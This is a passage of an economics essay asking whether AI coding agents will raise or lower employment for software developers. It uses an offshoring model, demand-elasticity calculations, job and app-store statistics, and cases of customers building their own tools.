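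Let w be the pay of the home workers whose tasks can move, and I the share of those tasks that foreigners do. Ω is what the whole set of tasks costs, as a fraction of its cost if home workers did everything. If foreigners do half the tasks for 60 percent of the home cost, Ω is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Pay then changes by

Δw = −ΔΩ + μ₁Δp − μ₂ΔI/(1 − I)

Here Δ means a proportional change when applied to w, Ω and p, and ΔI is the increase in the share I. The variable p is the relative price of the goods that use a lot of these workers' labour, and μ₁ and μ₂ are numbers that depend on the economy and are usually zero or positive.

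The term −ΔΩ is the productivity effect. Suppose better communications lower Ω from 0.8 to 0.7. Firms that use a lot of this labour save the most, so they expand and compete for workers. In a small economy with two industries and two kinds of worker, nothing offsets this. Pay rises until the whole set of tasks costs as much as before, an increase of about 14 percent (0.8/0.7 = 1.14). The workers whose tasks went abroad therefore gain, as if they had become more productive.

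The relative-price effect, μ₁Δp, usually lowers these workers' pay, because when a large country produces more of the goods that became cheaper to make, the price of those goods falls.

The last term is the labour-supply effect: people who have lost tasks look for other work, as if the workforce had grown. With half the tasks abroad, the same home workers can staff twice as much production, and with 60 percent abroad, 2.5 times as much. If there is not enough demand for what they can do, their pay falls.

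Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg worked out which effect wins in a small country that makes a single product. The first tasks to leave always lower pay, because firms are not yet saving anything on tasks already abroad. Later, further offshoring raises pay if

σγη > 1 − θ

where θ is these workers' share of total cost, γ is the share of spending on their tasks that goes abroad, η measures how steeply the cost of moving further tasks rises, and σ measures how easily firms can use more of these tasks in place of other people's. Suppose coding makes up 60 percent of the cost of software and η is 1. With Ω at 0.8, γ is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so coders gain only if σ is above 1.07. That seems unlikely, since more code rarely makes up for not knowing what to build. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated an elasticity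 of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Their number measures something slightly different from σ, but it suggests that cheaper coding would help specifiers more than coders.

The reasoning applies to machines as well as foreign workers, as long as firms keep the savings. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg contrast offshoring with immigration, where the immigrants earn the home wage and the firm has no savings to expand with. Firms also save nothing if the owners of the machines can charge whatever the work is worth, as in the main version of Ide and Talamàs's model. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also assume that everyone who loses a task finds another, so only pay adjusts, and employment stays the same. To estimate the number of jobs, we need to know how much demand grows.

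### How much more software people would have to buy

In this illustrative example, a piece of software costs 100, all of it for people's work. Specifying, designing and checking cost 40, and coding costs 60. A machine then does the coding for 6, so the total cost falls to 46. Suppose the price falls by the same amount.

The price elasticity of demand, ε, says how strongly buyers respond. If it is constant, they buy 0.46^(−ε) times as much software as before. Each piece now needs 40 of human work instead of 100, so the total is

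40 × 0.46^(−ε)

| Elasticity | Software bought (before = 1) | Human work (before = 100) | Change in specifying work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 59 | +47% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 87 | +117% |
| 1.18 | 2.50 | 100 | +150% |
| 1.5 | 3.21 | 128 | +221% |
| 2 | 4.73 | 189 | +373% |

The amount of specifying work grows at any demand elasticity above zero, but total human work holds steady or grows only if the elasticity is about 1.18 or more. Between those two values, demand for specifiers rises while the profession as a whole shrinks.

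The threshold is above 1 because, at an elasticity of exactly 1, total spending on software stays the same but 13 percent of it now goes to the machine. The machine's real share may well be smaller. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that Claude Code cost an average of $13 per developer per active day. That is about 2 percent of the average American developer's salary, which Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, puts at $148,000. Heavy users spend $500 to $2,000 a month, or 4 to 16 percent of that salary.

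Other assumptions matter more:

| Assumption | Elasticity that keeps human work steady |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.18 |
| Checking the machine's code raises human work per piece from 40 to 50 | 1.20 |
| The machine also takes over half of the specifying, for 2 | 1.26 |
| Specifiers cost 1,200 a day and coders 800, and the number of people has to hold steady | 1.52 |
| Sellers pass on only half of the saving | 2.91 |

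If AI takes over half of the specifying, specifying work for people no longer grows automatically, and it shrinks if the elasticity of demand is below about 0.54. When sellers keep half the saving, the price falls only to 73, which gives buyers much less reason to order more.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a whole labour market and reaches a gloomier result. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 at 8. Firms in the simulation can put AI workers into newly created positions as well as old ones, whereas the example above assumes that people do all the specifying. The difference between the two results shows roughly how much the optimistic case depends on that assumption.

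### Whether demand has grown enough

Evidence on the real elasticity of demand for software is indirect. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) compares American software output, adjusted for price changes, with the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. But output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed more developers. Bessen, an economist, concludes that demand for software has been elastic enough for higher productivity to create jobs.

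Dividing the growth rate of software by that of output per developer gives a crude elasticity. Over the whole period, output per developer grew by about 4.2 percent a year. If prices fell at the same rate, each 1 percent fall in price went with 2.2 percent more software, which is well above 1.18. However, people would have bought more software even at constant prices, because they acquired smartphones and companies moved their business online. If such changes explain 5 points of the 9.3 percent annual growth in software, the elasticity is about 1.0, and total human work in the example would shrink. The historical record is therefore consistent with either a rise or a fall in total human work.

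The number of people needed also depends on how quickly productivity rises. Output per developer in 2025 was 2.5 times its 2003 level, the same improvement as in the example, where 40 units of human work produce what used to take 100. The industry had 22 years to find uses for the additional software, and it may have far fewer if AI brings another improvement of that size.

Bessen sees two ways the growth in jobs could end. First, people could run out of things they want software to do. This happened with cloth. Textile machinery lowered its price for more than a century, and employment grew because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Second, software could come to need no human labour, which he does not expect in the near future because people have to design new products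 and verify the results.

So far, total employment has not fallen. Bessen counts a record 2.5 million American developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 1.7 million jobs is much lower, but it also grew. Lemire reports that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021. Job advertisements, however, have declined. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that an index of advertisements for software developers fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 78.3 in October 2026, though most of the fall came before ChatGPT and the index has risen 16 percent since January 2025. Total employment can also be at a record while firms hire fewer juniors, as the studies of individual firms found they do.

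The evidence that people are producing more software is clearer than the evidence that they are using more of it. Demirer and colleagues matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had been active a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, adopters made 180 percent more commits, which are recorded changes to the code. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to bottlenecks in the steps where people still review and assemble the code.

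The research firm Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect*. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that each month's new apps, taken together, were used no more in their first three months than earlier groups had been. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. If that pattern held for all software, elasticity would be low and the outlook for developers poor. But many phone apps are free, so their makers compete for attention more than on price, and the study left out the software that companies write for themselves, which more developers probably work on.

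By contrast, Malo and colleagues report that purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But the official statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so if a team builds twice as much with the same staff, measured investment does not rise.

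Optimists often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A case closer to software development is accounting, where software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs even as the industry grew (Fortune, 2026). Bookkeepers who could not do an accountant's work gained nothing from that growth, and coders who can't specify may be in the same position. Some optimists also have a financial interest in the outcome. Willison (2026) recommends "a big grain of salt" for the views of GitLab, which sells software tools by the seat and so earns more when there are more developers.

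Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers. He thinks companies lack good ideas rather than programmers, and that one freelancer with AI now does the work of several. He also expects the largest wave of new software to come from people such as restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who have never employed developers and never will. If he is right, even a high elasticity may not help the profession, because the calculation above counts all human work on software, including what restaurant owners do themselves.

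### People who build their own tools

Malo and colleagues looked for evidence that customers are doing this. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses, 32 percent said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build the product or feature itself. The survey did not cover whether these tools worked or how much money the software sellers lost. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of developers, 13,338 people said they built software in-house. Most made small scripts or tools for their team, and 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid product.

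The agents are good enough for many such tools. In Vibe Code Bench, agents build web applications from short specifications, and an automatic tester then clicks through them. Nine recent models averaged between 86 and 92 percent. These scores don't measure the share of applications without faults, and a customer would have to set up the environment that the benchmark provides.

For each task, Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying software with the full cost of building it, including checking, hosting, upkeep and the expected cost of failures. Suppose the online shop's manager pays 160 a month for a returns service and considers replacing it with her own tool. With invented figures for three years:

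| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Subscription | 5,760 |
| Agent | 200 |
| Four days of her time to specify and check, at 300 | 1,200 |
| Hosting, at 20 a month | 720 |
| Upkeep, a quarter of a day each month | 2,700 |
| A 5 percent chance of a failure that costs 20,000, such as mass double refunds | 1,000 |
| Total for her own tool | 5,820 |

The agent's bill hardly matters here. The choice depends on upkeep and the risk of failure, so she should keep the subscription. But if she pays an experienced developer 500 to review the tool, and this cuts the chance of failure to 1 percent, the total cost of building falls to 5,520, slightly less than the subscription. Engineers could find a lot of work reviewing other people's tools in this way, as many small jobs.

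Who can specify a tool well depends on what the tool does. A nurse knows how a ward hands over its patients, and an accountant knows which expenses a tax office will question. If they build their own tools, they don't have to explain these things to a developer, which removes much of the knowledge transfer that made offshoring expensive. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and recognised that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although the code had passed its numerical tests. A programmer who didn't know the physics would probably have accepted it.

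Product managers, who decide what a company's product should do, are also well placed to specify software. At the software company Lucid, the product team compared commercial tools and then built its own, called Archie, for researching customer accounts. The team had to deal with usage costs, code review and security, and was unsure about maintenance. This account comes from Lucid, and people at a software firm have engineers nearby, so we can't infer from it how staff on a hospital ward would manage.

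Former programmers have the opposite strengths. They know what tends to go wrong but may have to learn the business. Adventures in Nodeland's *Software Engineering Splits in Three* (2026) proposes a job for them, the "software plumber", who builds and repairs custom software for local firms that could never afford it before, such as a dental practice or a wine distributor. The idea is plausible, and it would turn some of Schmidt's restaurant owners into paying clients, but for now freelance markets offer little support for it. Fiverr, a website where small clients hire freelancers, lost 21.9 percent of its active buyers in a year, according to Malo and colleagues, and its management partly blamed AI. Fiverr also sells design, writing and other services, so software may have done better or worse than the average.

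### Answering for software that other people depend on

A tool with one user can fail without much harm, but it becomes dangerous when customers depend on it. Laycock (2026), in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, describes executives who build an app over a weekend and then ask why their engineers aren't ten times as fast. She points out that these executives have not had to consider questions such as whether the app protects customer data, what happens when another service fails, whether it would pass an audit and whether anyone will understand it in two years. In her view, experienced engineers become more important because they can judge whether software is safe to rely on.

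*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the practice of building software by describing it casually to an AI, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The site exposed 1.5 million API keys, which programs use like passwords to identify themselves. Someone trying out such a site can see that the posts appear and the buttons work. They have no reason to check whether strangers can read the database unless they know that leaving it exposed is a common mistake. An acceptance scenario can catch the fault, but only if somebody thinks to write it.

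Even professionals produce unfinished work at this speed. Malo and colleagues studied the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and AI tools were credited in at least 61 percent of the recorded changes. The project's own plans list nine of the programs as alpha and three as pre-alpha, both early test stages, and put their median readiness for real work at 50 percent. The unfinished work includes much of the reliability that customers of the original programs pay for.

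The case for experienced engineers is therefore strong, but it gives little reason to employ as many of them as today. Laycock, whose company sells engineering expertise, expects them to design the rules, platforms and checks within which other people and agents can safely build thousands of features. A small amount of this work can support a lot of development. Adventures in Nodeland expects a company that once hired twenty developers from a consultancy for eighteen months to hire one senior architect for two days a week instead, to advise its own staff and review what they and the AI produce. Twenty full-time developers work as many days as fifty such architects, so the consultancy would need fifty times as many clients to keep the same number of people busy. Most of those clients would presumably be firms that have never bought custom software.
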